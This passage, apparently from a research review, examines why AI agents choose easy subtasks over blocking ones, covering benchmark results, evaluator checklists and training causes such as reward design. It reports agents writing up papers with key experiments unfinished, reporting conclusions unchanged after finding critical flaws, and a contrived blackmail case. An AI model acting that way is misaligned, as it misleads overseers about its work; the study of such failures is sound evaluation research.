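An agent can also make the opposite mistake and use its whole budget on a task it can't finish. In one R³-Bench run, DeepSeek-Chat had ten actions for six coding problems. It used all ten on one problem, failed to solve it and never opened the other five. In separate runs, the same model had solved four of those five at least once with only two actions each. After five actions on the first problem, it still had enough left to try two of them.

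Starting with the problem was reasonable, because the benchmark classed it as easy and the model had once solved it in three actions. The agent's mistake was to keep fixing whatever error came next without reconsidering that choice. Each fix probably looked worthwhile by itself.

This result wasn't unusual. Wang and colleagues looked at problems that an agent missed under a tight budget but that a better division of the budget would have covered. Spending on other problems was the main cause of 59% of these misses for Claude Opus 4.8 and 66% for GPT-5.5. The comparison uses hindsight, so no real agent could have avoided every miss. But with looser budgets, most of the models more often abandoned a problem after partial progress, so telling agents to give up sooner would fix the first error and worsen the second.

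Agents are poor at noticing that a task is hopeless. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed agents' logs to them turn by turn and asked how much more budget they needed, or whether success was now impossible. In runs that went on to fail, agents that had used 60% of the budget still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested older or smaller models and found that they recognised an unsolvable task in only 32 of 360 attempts, and wrongly declared a solvable task impossible in one of 1,440.

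People often persist with a task because of what they have already put into it, but this may not be why agents do. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found essentially no sunk-cost effect when it gave written scenarios to gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. It tested only one model, and reading about someone else's investment is different from being nine actions into a repair. Still, optimism looks like the better explanation, since every model Lin and colleagues tested underestimated the remaining work more often than it overestimated it.

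A simple remedy is to have the agent regularly predict whether it can still succeed, and to stop the run when it predicts failure. Lin and colleagues calculate that this would save 28–64% of the tokens used in failed runs and lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Stopping early is worthwhile if the agent can use the saved tokens for other useful work, but it may not be if a single success is worth far more than the tokens.

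An evaluator also cannot assume that an agent adjusts its choices to its budget. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 questions that required an expensive research tool. The model used the tool for none of them on a tight budget and for only 2.6% on a budget about twice what was needed. On questions that cheap evidence could answer, a Gemini model used the expensive tool 19.4% of the time on a loose budget, up from 1.4% on a tight one.

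### A checklist for judging the order

Before calling an agent's choice myopic, an evaluator should be able to answer these questions:

1. What is the objective? Find out whether the user benefits from each piece as it arrives or only from the finished project.
2. Is there a deadline, or a real chance that the run will end early? If so, compare what each order would have delivered by then.
3. How many workers are there, and was anyone waiting for the easy subtask?
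4. How likely was this particular agent to fail at each subtask, and would a failure have ended the project or only ruled out one route?
5. What would each subtask have revealed, and could the agent still have changed its plan in response?

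## Checking whether an agent prefers the easy subtask

Answering these questions can show whether an agent chose badly, but not whether it chose the subtask because it was easy. One way to find out is to put the agent in the same situation twice and offer the easy subtask in only one of the runs.

### Taking the easy subtask away

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* using ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent gives text commands such as "go to", "take" and "clean". At each step, the agent had to pick from a list of possible commands and give each one a probability. The researchers tested three models built for such choices, including JEV from TypeSafe AI, and three set-ups of general language models, two using Qwen3.8-27B and one using GPT-6 Luna.

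Some ALFWorld tasks have two parts that the agent can do in either order, such as putting two pencils in a drawer. In others the order matters, as when the agent has to heat a mug before putting it on a side table. JEV completed 70.8% of the tasks with two independent parts, but only 14.7% of those with ordered parts.

That gap could arise because heating a mug means finding and operating an appliance, and JEV might just be bad at using microwaves. So Liu and colleagues collected 116 states, from 66 tasks, in which the agent was standing at the destination with an object that it still had to clean, heat or cool. It could put the object down with one command, or walk away and do the missing step first. They asked each model for its next action under the full goal ("put a heated mug on the side table") and again under a goal without the placement ("heat a mug"). They kept the history, current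 observation, available commands and remaining budget the same.

| JEV's next action | Full goal | Placement removed |
|---|---|---|
| A step towards cleaning, heating or cooling | 14.6% | 77.6% |
| Putting the object down | 63.8% | 2.5% |
| Anything else | 21.6% | 19.9% |

All six models shifted in the same direction. Shortening the goal helped JEV, so it evidently could already heat a mug, and the placement drew it away from doing so.

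The test doesn't rule out every kind of ignorance, because a model can know how to heat a mug without realising that it has to do so first. Liu and colleagues therefore added the reminder "Consider possible dependencies among task requirements" to the prompt, which changed the six models' success rates by between −2.8 and +5.2 percentage points. They then added a worked example explaining that the agent must heat a mug before placing it on a table, and this helped more. The two Qwen set-ups rose from 41.7% to 58.3% and from 46.6% to 58.6%, and OpenAI's GPT Decisions rose from 20.8% to 32.1%. These models had probably failed partly because they didn't understand the order. JEV improved only from 19.0% to 24.1%, even though the example nearly gave away the answer.

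The models also differed widely in how much the distraction hurt their performance. Starting from the saved states, Perplexity's Decider v1.2 completed 89.7% of the tasks without help. In ordinary runs it completed only 18.8% of the heating tasks, so it was probably failing most of those at some other point.

### Other explanations for the same mistake

Putting the mug down is easy, it can be done immediately, and its command names things that appear in the goal. Taking away the placement removes all three attractions at once, so the experiment can't show which one distracts the model.

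*Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) suggests that JEV chooses poorly because it has trouble predicting outcomes, though it compares them well, and not because it avoids effort. For example, the command "go to sinkbasin 1" doesn't show that the agent could clean a knife there. When code adds "Then: clean butterknife 2 with sinkbasin 1", JEV no longer has to predict that outcome, and it chooses better. A model with this weakness would neglect the same subtasks as one that preferred easy work, but the remedy would be to spell out what each step makes possible.

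*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) also found that JEV's weak point was picking the next subgoal. On 644 ALFWorld states, giving JEV the relevant facts raised its accuracy by 5.3 points, while telling it the next subgoal raised accuracy by 16.3 points. When asked to name the next subgoal, JEV was right 66.8% of the time.

But JEV also gets the order wrong when no option is easier. In another test, it was given a log of events and a list of rules, and had to apply the first rule whose condition held. In 125 of its 251 errors, it applied a later rule whose condition also held. Each answer was a single choice, so the wrong rule was no quicker to apply than the right one. JEV may therefore have trouble with order in general, and its apparent preference for easy subtasks may be one symptom.

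An experiment could separate these explanations by moving the side table far enough away that placing the mug takes as many commands as heating it. If the agent still chooses to place the mug, ease isn't the reason.

ALFWorld is also very different from a research project. The episodes lasted at most 30 actions, and the general models had their reasoning switched off. Mistakes there are often easy to undo, since an agent that puts a mug down too early can pick it up again. Li and colleagues calculate that 86–90% of wrong choices by the more competent fast models in ALFWorld added at most one step. An agent might take more care when a mistake would lose it a day.

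### What agents do in long research runs

Rerunning a ten-week project without one of its subtasks would be expensive, so most of the evidence about longer projects comes from logs. Logs record what an agent did, but researchers who read them often add their own interpretation of why the agent did it.

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent design an image-recognition network over about ten weeks. The agent tested roughly a hundred ideas, one at a time, and recorded the motivation, change and result for each. Whenever a prominent bold idea failed, the agent went back to small changes for several turns, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt. It also kept working close to its latest success and left several directions from its brief untouched until a person prompted it.

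Near the end, one change improved accuracy by 0.26 points. The agent's next five ideas were variations on that change, and all failed. During this stretch it wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", then proposed another variation.

Safdar and Saadeldin interpret this as risk aversion and success-chasing, but there are other possible explanations. A researcher whose bold idea has just failed has some reason to expect less from the next one. The workflow also required the agent to build on its best version so far and discard any change that didn't immediately improve the result. Small changes are a sensible way to meet those requirements, and Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's caution to the workflow.

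The study's best evidence comes from giving the same agent access to research papers, permission to edit code and encouragement to try new mechanisms. The share of its ideas that changed code rather than settings rose from 5% to 76%. The three interventions were introduced together, so we can't tell which one mattered. Easy ideas could also produce large gains. The agent's first idea, a change of settings, produced 21.4 of the 26.9 points it gained on the first dataset. All of these results come from a single run.

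*AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that put agents through thousands of rounds of research in more than ten fields. Agents gave up on ideas after one negative result. After several failures, they sometimes declared a project ready to write up and produced a manuscript with the key experiments unfinished. When a task was ambiguous, they completed "the most legible subtask".

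Giving up after one result is stopping early, but writing the paper too soon looks more like myopic selection, since an agent can nearly always finish a manuscript. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a lack of motivation and read the agent's "we can write the paper now" as "I do not want to keep experimenting". However, an agent that sincerely overrated its evidence would have written the same thing. They give no counts for these patterns, and they class early abandonment as visible and fixable in one table but as invisible and unsolved in another.

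*InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports an older example from tests of models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. One agent had about 21 hours left when it killed a training run that needed about 10. It wrote that the training was very slow, its time was limited, and a "simpler approach" might train faster. Wu and colleagues call this impatience, but an agent that miscalculated the time would behave in much the same way. An evaluator could check by asking the agent, before it decides, how long the run will take and how much time remains. If it gets both right and still kills the run, impatience becomes more plausible.

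### Do newer agents still do this?

One excerpt from 2025 is weak evidence about today's agents, but researchers still see agents narrowing their search too soon. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that frontier coding agents began with varied ideas and then settled into exhaustive sweeps of settings and combinations of existing models. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), one run spent five iterations in a row trying to improve an earlier design, and every result fell within 0.008 of the others. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that agents in pilot runs often committed to an approach too quickly, so the researchers told them to explore for a minimum amount of time.

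As with the household models, advice alone may not help much. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tended to write its report after one shallow pass. A paragraph urging it to borrow mechanisms from other fields made it combine ideas sooner, but it still stopped after one pass. An outer loop that could reject a result that looked finished made it continue, at least in one logged run.

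Narrowing the search is a mistake only if a broader search would have done better, and *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) provides some evidence that it would have. Independent runs on the same task levelled off at substantially different scores, and the gaps remained even after considerable extra computing time. The researchers used the differences between runs to push an ongoing run to explore more broadly. Across 13 tasks, this method did better than both a single run and the best of several independent runs with the same amount of computing. The agents had evidently been missing better options, though not necessarily because those options were harder.

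Some of the evidence counts against a simple preference for cheap work. The agents in *AutoResearch at Production Scale* chose experiments without weighing what they would cost, treating a 15-hour run on several GPUs like a 30-minute test. An agent that was trying to save computing time wouldn't do that. (It might still be saving its own effort, since launching a long run takes no more work than launching a short one.)

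How often agents choose badly also depends on the task. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) examined failed runs by agents that search for answers to questions. A bad choice of search direction accounted for about 78% of failures on the BrowseComp benchmark but only about 6% on the GAIA benchmark.

Reasoning seems to help, too. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6.1 with reasoning on chose correctly in 88.4% of states, compared with 76.3% for JEV. On the test with the list of rules, only 26 of GPT-6.1's 86 errors came after it had read all the relevant facts correctly. So the household experiment probably overstates how easily a reasoning model gets distracted, at least on short tasks.

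*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest data on long runs. It tested eight systems, including one built on Claude Opus 4.8, on 100 research tasks and sorted the failures in all 800 runs into 45 patterns. The patterns closest to myopic selection are refining a local optimum, stopping early and sticking with a failed approach. Together these made up only about 3% of the failures. That may be an undercount, because none of the 45 patterns is myopic selection itself, and the researchers filed their clearest example of it under a different heading.

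In a much more common pattern, seen in 82.5% of the runs, the agent found a critical flaw in its own work, wrote it down, and reported its conclusion unchanged. Fixing the flaw was surely the more important subtask, and finishing the report was the easier one. But every run had a fixed budget, and Fei and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out resource pressure as a cause of some failures. Identifying which of these cases are myopic requires checking what the agent could still have done at the time.

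### Reading a log one decision at a time

Fei and colleagues' clearest example, which is a good one to practise on, is an agent that had to recover hidden parameters in six physics problems. Its score was its average improvement on a reference solution across the six. After four attempts it had beaten the reference on four problems, but it scored −12.1 on one about Darcy flow, the movement of fluid through porous material, which pulled the average down to −2.03. An evaluator could read the log as follows.

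1. Find each point where the agent finished, dropped or switched a subtask, and list everything that it could have done next. Take the list from the brief as well as from the agent's notes, because the notes will leave out any direction that the agent ignored. Here, all six problems were still open.

2. Mark the subtasks that block the result, using only what the agent could have known at that point. In most projects this means recalculating slack. Here, it only takes a look at the scores: Darcy flow was doing most of the damage, followed by another problem at −2.38.

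3. Record what the agent did and, separately, the reason it gave. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent shows why these need separate columns, since it wrote about pivoting and didn't pivot. The physics agent called Darcy flow "dominant", made one more attempt at it and concluded that it was "data-limited". It then raised a problem that it was already winning from 0.38 to 0.79.

4. Estimate what the alternative was worth. The improvement raised the average by 0.07. Moving Darcy flow from −12.1 to about −11.7 would have done the same.

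5. Rule out the failures that look like myopia. Did the agent stop with budget left, do the right subtask carelessly, lack the skill for the blocking subtask, or lose track of its goal?

The physics agent hadn't stopped working, because it went on to improve another problem. More careful work on that problem would hardly have changed an average that included −12.1, so carelessness wasn't the cause. The agent also hadn't forgotten the goal, because it correctly named the problem that mattered most.

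The remaining explanation is skill, since the agent may have been unable to improve Darcy flow any further. If Darcy flow really had reached the limit of its data, moving on was the right decision. The agent's earlier attempts had raised that score from −56.5, which suggests that it could make progress but doesn't show that more was possible. To find out, the evaluator could restart the agent from the same point several times and have it work only on Darcy flow. Fei and colleagues' conclusion that the agent "optimized what was easy to improve rather than what mattered" is plausible, but whether it holds depends on the results of those restarts.

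The other neglected problem, the one at −2.38, has a simpler explanation. The agent's log listed it among five wins. An agent that thinks it has already won a problem will naturally leave it alone, whether or not it prefers easy work. So before calling a choice myopic, the evaluator should check that the agent had its facts right. Li and colleagues add that those facts must also be enough to determine the right choice. If two situations share the same facts but call for different actions, the agent may have been missing some other fact.

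What the evaluator reads also matters. Fei and colleagues measured how well two automated judges agreed with human experts, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A judge that saw only the transcript scored 0.53, while one that could also open the code, data and run logs scored 0.75. Many failures show up only when someone compares the report with the files.

The wording of the judge's question also matters. Liu and colleagues showed JEV complete household runs and asked whether each action had helped. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored actions that achieved a subgoal 0.36 higher than actions that changed nothing. When they asked whether the task would succeed, the gap was only 0.05. JEV's answers about whether each action had helped were also useful for training another agent. Hindsight is a good way to find the decisions worth examining, but the evaluator should then judge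 each one using only the log before it, so that it doesn't mistake a lucky choice for a wise one.

An evaluator who controls the logging could have the agent record its reason, effort estimate and expected result before it starts each subtask. Reasons written afterwards are less useful, because the agent may adjust them to fit the result. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* describes a system that pairs each experiment's prediction with its outcome on a card that nobody can edit. The evaluator should also sample decisions at random from both successful and failed runs, since suspicious choices picked from failed runs will make almost any agent look myopic.

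### What would count against a finding of myopia

A choice wasn't myopic if it left the expected result no worse, or if forced attempts at the blocking subtask keep failing.

An evaluator could be right that the agent chose badly and still be wrong about why. If the evaluator deletes the easy subtask and the agent finds something else to polish instead of turning to the blocking one, that particular easy subtask wasn't what kept it from the blocking work. If the agent keeps choosing the same subtask after the evaluator has made it much harder, it wasn't choosing it because it was easy. And if a change to the workflow's rules makes the behaviour disappear, the evaluator should fix the rules before blaming the model.

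Caution can also look like a preference for easy steps. In Li and colleagues' customer service simulations, GPT-6.1 replied to the customer in 16.7% of the cases where it should have used a tool, typically to make a change the customer had just confirmed. They attribute this to caution. The model was also more accurate than four of the other strong models when a reply was the right next step, which a tendency to avoid work would not explain.

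Finally, the evaluator may be wrong about which action is best. Li and colleagues replayed GPT-6.1's apparent mistakes in three simulated environments and calculated the best possible continuation from each. Of the apparent mistakes it made after reading every fact correctly, 34% in ALFWorld were as good as the best available action, as were 64% and 96% in the other two environments. As agents improve, more of their apparent mistakes will be good choices that the evaluator hadn't thought of.

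## Testing whether training causes the preference

If these checks all indicate that an agent favours easy subtasks, training is an obvious possible cause, and the preference could arise at any of its stages. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual sequence. A model first learns to predict text, mostly from the web. Then, in *supervised fine-tuning*, it learns to reproduce worked examples. In *reinforcement learning*, it attempts tasks, and the training program makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. A complete attempt is called a *rollout*, and an *outcome reward* is a score that depends only on the rollout's final result.

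The preference could come from the reward, the tasks the model practises on, the examples it copied beforehand, or none of these. Each possibility predicts different results, so experiments can tell them apart.

### One score for every action

Many researchers train agents with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *BLPO*, set out the calculation, which goes as follows:

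1. The model makes several attempts at the same task from the same starting point. Chen and colleagues use eight.
2. The program adds up the rewards in each attempt to get a total, *R*.
3. It calculates each attempt's *advantage*: (*R* − group average) / group standard deviation.
4. If the advantage is positive, the program makes every action in that attempt more likely in future. If it is negative, the program makes every action less likely.

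Plain GRPO doesn't try to solve *credit assignment*, the problem of deciding which actions deserve credit. In a successful rollout, it gives making plots as much credit as running the decisive experiment.

These errors in credit tend to cancel out, so they don't necessarily teach an agent to prefer easy work. For example, the research agent with ten hours finds an answer 75% of the time if it starts with the comparison and 50% of the time if it starts with the plots. Suppose an answer earns a reward of 1 and nothing else counts. In a typical group with four rollouts of each kind, three comparison-first rollouts and two plots-first rollouts succeed. Each success has an advantage of 0.77 and each failure −1.29. Starting with the plots gets undeserved credit in two rollouts, but its average advantage is still −0.26, compared with 0.26 for starting with the comparison. With enough rollouts, the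 outcome reward teaches the agent to start with the comparison.

Equal credit is therefore more likely to preserve a bad habit than to create one. If the agent already starts with the plots 95% of the time, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain no comparison-first rollout (0.95⁸ = 0.66), so training on those groups can't reveal that starting with the comparison is better. If training allows eleven hours instead of ten, both orders succeed equally often, so nothing discourages the habit. Yet starting with the plots still lowers the chance of an answer from 75% to 50% when a user allows only ten hours. If every rollout in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

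If equal credit causes the preference, it should exist before reinforcement learning starts, persist through training with generous budgets, and fade under tight deadlines.

The evidence on this is thin. *TrajEvolve* (2026) blames indiscriminate updates for encouraging redundant steps on WebShop, a simulated online shop, but this is an interpretation of learning curves rather than a direct test. Results from ALFWorld point the other way. Liu and colleagues give success rates for a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, after GRPO with outcome rewards alone. It completed 53.5% of the tasks with two independent parts, but 84.5% of cleaning tasks, 78.2% of heating tasks and 59.7% of cooling tasks, where one part has to come first. If outcome rewards had taught it to grab the easy part, the ordered tasks should have come out worse. (Success rates are an indirect measure of choice, because an agent can put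 down a cold mug, pick it up again and still succeed.)

### Pay for each finished item

Partial credit produces a preference for easy work more directly. In the seven-task project, a lone agent that does the shortest subtasks first has finished three of them after 6 hours, while one that puts the critical path first has finished only the data pipeline. If rollouts stop at hour 6 and each finished subtask earns a point, shortest-first wins by 3 to 1, and at hour 14 it still leads by 5 to 4. The model will learn to do the shortest subtasks first because that order earns more reward. The lead disappears only if rollouts continue to hour 20, when both agents have finished all seven subtasks.

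GRPO can also amplify a small amount of partial credit. Suppose an answer is worth 100 points and the plots 5. None of the eight rollouts finds an answer, but four finish the plots. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the 5-point gap into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for a 100-point gap. On projects that are too hard for the model, training may teach only the easy subtask.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a success earns 10 points and each malformed output loses 0.1. If all eight rollouts fail and one of them contains a single malformed output, that rollout's advantage is about −2.6 and the others' about +0.4, so the 0.1-point formatting penalty determines the whole update. This does no obvious harm, but a 0.1-point reward for tidy documentation would work the same way. When Liu and colleagues added scores for individual actions, they deliberately did not divide by the standard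 deviation, so that groups with similar scores would cause only small adjustments.

There is a way to pay for progress without changing which behaviour is best. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe this method, called potential-based reward shaping. It replaces the reward *r* for each step with

*r* + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state),

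where Φ measures progress in a given state and γ sets how much later rewards count. The agent gains when progress rises and pays the gain back when progress falls. If γ is 1, everything in between cancels, and a rollout's total bonus is its final progress minus its initial progress. If the designer also sets the progress of the final state to zero, all rollouts from the same start get the same bonus, so it can't favour one order over another.

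But a reward given at hour 6 and equal to the number of finished subtasks doesn't meet these conditions, and neither do the milestone rewards that Wang and colleagues use to train web-browsing agents. They acknowledge that their method departs from the classical one, but also write that milestones help "without biasing the agent against the primary, ground-truth objective". That may be true in practice, but the theory no longer guarantees it.

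If partial credit causes the preference, the agent's choices should depend on the points each task earns rather than the effort it takes. Suppose a designer awards 4 points for the pipeline instead of 1. Critical-first then leads by 4 to 3 at hour 6, and a model trained with the new points should start with the pipeline, even though it is just as hard to build.

### Rewards that shrink with every step

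*Discounting* multiplies a reward by a fixed factor for each step the agent takes before earning it. At 0.98 per step, a reward of 1 after 5 steps is worth 0.90, while a reward of 3 after 100 steps is worth only 0.40. An agent with time for only one should take the smaller reward. If it has time for both, it gets a total of 1.26 by starting with the smaller and 0.52 by starting with the larger, because the smaller delays the larger by only 5 steps.

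A length penalty instead subtracts a fixed amount per step. In this example, a penalty above 0.021 points per step makes the small reward the better choice for an agent that can stop once it has earned that reward. But an agent that will do both tasks takes 105 steps in either order, so its penalty is the same. A length penalty is therefore more likely to train an agent to stop early, whereas discounting could train it to start with easy work.

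Agent training doesn't always discount future rewards. In Chen and colleagues' method, the GRPO part adds up rewards without discounting, and only an extra comparison between individual steps uses a discount. Wang and colleagues include a discount factor in their objective. These are research methods and don't show what the largest AI companies do. A factor of 0.98 per step would be a strange choice for long projects, though, because a reward 1,000 steps away would keep less than two billionths of its value.

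An evaluator could look for discounting by varying a task's steps and hours separately. Starting a long training run takes one step, however many hours the run lasts, so a per-step discount barely penalises it. Discounting might therefore explain why some research agents treated a 15-hour run like a 30-minute test, but they would also do this if they didn't know how long the run would take.

### Short tasks that a program can check

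Even a reward that measures exactly the right thing can fail to correct a bad habit if the habit never lowers the reward on the training tasks. Fixing the simplest failing test first does little harm in a twenty-minute task, and training tasks can be short. Liu and colleagues' household runs were short, for example, and their WebShop rollouts were limited to 15 actions. Automatic scoring also needs a clear test of success, so the model practises on work that has one. It might then neglect subtasks that no program can check, such as choosing the right research question.

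However, the claim that training tasks are short is becoming less reliable. Lambert estimates that agentic reinforcement learning uses around a million environments, and *Avalon-M1* (2026) lists 147 environments containing 2.2 million tasks, with a stated focus on long ones. Long tasks don't necessarily teach an agent to prioritize, because they may allow enough time to do everything. *Avalon-M1* also picks environments by how fast the model's performance on them is changing. This reduces practice on work the model has mastered, but presumably also on work still too hard for it to make any progress on.

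A habit can also spread because it happens to accompany success. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how to calculate this. Let *s* be 1 for a rollout that starts with an easy subtask and 0 for any other, and let ω be the factor by which one training update changes a rollout's probability. Then

change in the share of easy-first rollouts = covariance of ω and *s*.

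Suppose 60% of rollouts start with an easy subtask, and an update multiplies their probability by 1.1 on average. The factor for the others must average 0.85 for the probabilities to add up to 1. The new share is 0.6 × 1.1 = 66%, a rise of 6 points. This equals the covariance between starting with an easy subtask and the factor, which is 0.66 − 0.60 = 0.06. Biologists use this relationship, called the Price equation, to calculate how natural selection changes a trait.

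Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on an artificial model with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward was the same in every condition and did not depend on the trait. The trait became more common when it was correlated with good actions and rarer when it was correlated with bad ones. So training can spread easy-first behaviour without rewarding it directly. The equation gives the size of the change but not the reason for it. Easy-first rollouts might succeed because their order is sensible, or because agents that start that way are also more careful.

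If the training tasks cause the preference, models trained with the same reward on different tasks should end up with different preferences. The preference for doing easy tasks first should strengthen during training if rollouts that do so tend to succeed, and weaken if they tend to fail.

### Habits copied from examples

The emergency doctors turned to easier patients when they were busy, and models learn from text written by people with similar habits. Models also learn from text written by other models. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, traced two unwanted behaviours in Google's Gemini, confusion about the date and blackmail in a very contrived scenario, largely to the model that had written its fine-tuning examples. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the examples removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts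 didn't. If a preference for easy work spreads in the same way, a developer could delete every example of doing easy tasks first and the new model could still learn the preference.

This can also happen late in training. Lambert describes recent recipes in which the final model learns from several specialist models, each trained with its own reinforcement learning. A preference that first appears at that stage might therefore come from a teacher rather than the final model's own rewards.

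In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that models can make short-sighted choices before reinforcement learning. They gave Google's Gemma2 models ten buttons with unknown average payoffs and 50 presses to earn as much as possible. The smallest model tried only four buttons on average, and the two larger ones tried 6.5. The models settled on the best button they had found, although an untried one might have been better.

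Schmied and colleagues then asked the largest model to work out the standard formula for balancing new buttons against familiar ones. Its reasoning was correct 87% of the time. In those cases, it still pressed the best familiar button 58% of the time and the button its own calculation favoured only 21% of the time.

Reinforcement learning made the smallest model less greedy. The share of buttons it tried had fallen by 10,000 updates, but by 30,000 it was 12% higher than at the start. An evaluator who tested only the 10,000-update version would have concluded that training made the model more greedy.

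The buttons were equally easy to press, so the experiment concerns caution about the unknown rather than a preference for easy work. The models were also small and are now old. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning generally makes models short-sighted.

The smallest model also tended to repeat itself. When its history showed one button pressed many times, it usually pressed that button again, even if the payoff was low. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this comes from learning to predict text. On a long project, an agent whose log is full of plotting might keep plotting for the same reason. The largest model mostly didn't have this habit, although it was still greedy.

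### Explanations that don't involve the reward

An agent may also choose an easy subtask because it lacks something at the moment of choosing. An evaluator can test for this without retraining the model:

| Possible cause | What to change |
|---|---|
| The agent can't foresee what a subtask leads to | State what each subtask makes possible |
| It doubts that it can do the blocking subtask | Tell it how often it succeeds when forced to try |
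| It has lost track of the plan | Restate the goal and the open subtasks just before it chooses |
| The instructions leave the priorities unclear | State what each part of the result is worth |
| Each agent in a team leaves the blocking subtask to the others | Make one agent responsible for it |

If one of these changes makes the agent switch to the blocking subtask, the evaluator can fix the problem with far less work than new training would take.

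Poor foresight is the best-supported explanation so far. In one household run that Liu and colleagues examined, an agent put a cold mug in a cabinet, took it out, heated it and put it back. They used JEV, the decision model from their goal-removal test, to score whether each action had helped. Given only the log up to that action, JEV scored the premature placement 0.79 and opening the microwave 0.20. Given the whole run, it scored them 0.60 and 0.76. JEV's training was the same both times, so the missing information must have caused the difference.

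Self-doubt seems less likely as a general explanation, because when agents in failing runs were asked about their chances of success, they were usually too optimistic. Losing track of the plan is a more plausible explanation. Wang and colleagues found that agents using Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck partway through nearly half of their web-browsing tasks. Adding a planner that broke the goal into subgoals raised the success rate by about 10 points without any training, though the planner may have helped agents look ahead as well as remember the plan. Vague instructions may explain why the research agents completed "the most legible subtask" when a task was ambiguous.

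These causes don't exclude training, which may be why a model has poor foresight in the first place.

### Why a cure doesn't identify the cause

Most training experiments in this area add information about individual steps and measure whether agents succeed more often. Liu and colleagues had JEV score every action after each rollout ended. They subtracted the group's average score, halved the result and added it to the GRPO advantage. The table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rates under different versions of the scoring.

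| What JEV saw | What it had to judge | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No JEV scores (GRPO alone) | – | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Log up to the action | Will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Log up to the action | Did the action help? | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Whole rollout | Will the task succeed? | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Whole rollout | Did the action help? | 82.9% | 71.4% |

The figures for GRPO alone come from an earlier study, so the comparison between JEV's own versions is cleaner. With the whole rollout visible, changing only the question raised success on ALFWorld from 69.3% to 82.9%. The better version also helped a 7-billion-parameter model, which beat GRPO alone by 6.2 points on ALFWorld and 7.5 points on WebShop. JEV's scores cost $22 to $30 per training run.

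More detailed credit can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues' method compares what happened after different actions taken from the same situation. In one ALFWorld rollout, picking up the remote control that the task required got negative credit from this comparison. In a WebShop rollout, so did selecting the blanket size that the customer wanted. Both were useful steps, but the rollouts used for comparison can differ in what happens afterwards. (The negative credit came from the comparison between steps, so it isn't evidence against outcome rewards.)

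They corrected this by pooling evidence from similar steps in other tasks. With the full method, the same small model succeeded on 94.0% of familiar kinds of ALFWorld tasks and 74.0% of WebShop tasks. When they pooled evidence only from repeats of the same task, ALFWorld success fell to 87.6%, lower than the 92.3% they got without any pooling, which suggests that extra credit based on too little evidence can be worse than no extra credit.

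Wang and colleagues report the largest gain. Training with milestone rewards raised the success rate of Google's Gemma3-12B on web-browsing tasks from 6.4% to 43.0%. But 6.4% is the score before this training, so the gain includes everything the model learned in training. The best earlier method for open models reached 38.4%, which suggests milestones account for only a small part of the gain.

None of these improvements shows that poor credit made agents prefer easy subtasks. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, JEV's scores raised success by 23.0 points on cooling tasks, where the order matters, and by 20.7 points on tasks where the agent examines an object under a lamp, which have no such ordering. Better credit therefore helped with much more than choosing the right order. The model also learns from it which early steps lead to later success, so better credit should help an agent with poor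 foresight, whatever caused the poor foresight.

In the button experiment, Schmied and colleagues added a bonus for each untried button during training, and the share of buttons that the model tried rose from 50% to 70%. But the models had neglected untried buttons before this training began, so although the bonus helped, the lack of one during training can't have been the original cause.

Even if improving credit assignment doesn't remove a preference, poor credit assignment might still have created it, because a model that never tries the alternative can't learn that the alternative is better.

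### An experiment that could separate the causes

To find the cause, researchers have to create the preference, or fail to, under controlled conditions. They could start with several copies of one fine-tuned model and train each with a different reward:

- an outcome reward alone;
- an outcome reward plus one point for every finished subtask;
- an outcome reward plus points that reflect each subtask's importance;
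- an outcome reward with discounting;
- an outcome reward plus hindsight scores for each action;
- rewards shuffled at random among rollouts, as a control.

All the copies should be trained on the same tasks for the same number of updates, with several runs for each reward using different random seeds. Two more comparisons would test the other ways training could cause the preference. One would compare short and long tasks under a single reward, and the other would compare fine-tuning examples from different teachers.

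Soubki and colleagues' second experiment is a good template for measuring the preference. They trained a small model on arithmetic questions that came with a user's hint, and rewarded only correct answers. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and a control group had none. Throughout training, they tested the model on the same 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints. They measured how much more often it picked a wrong answer when the hint named that answer than when the hint named the other one. The Price equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes over 100 updates.

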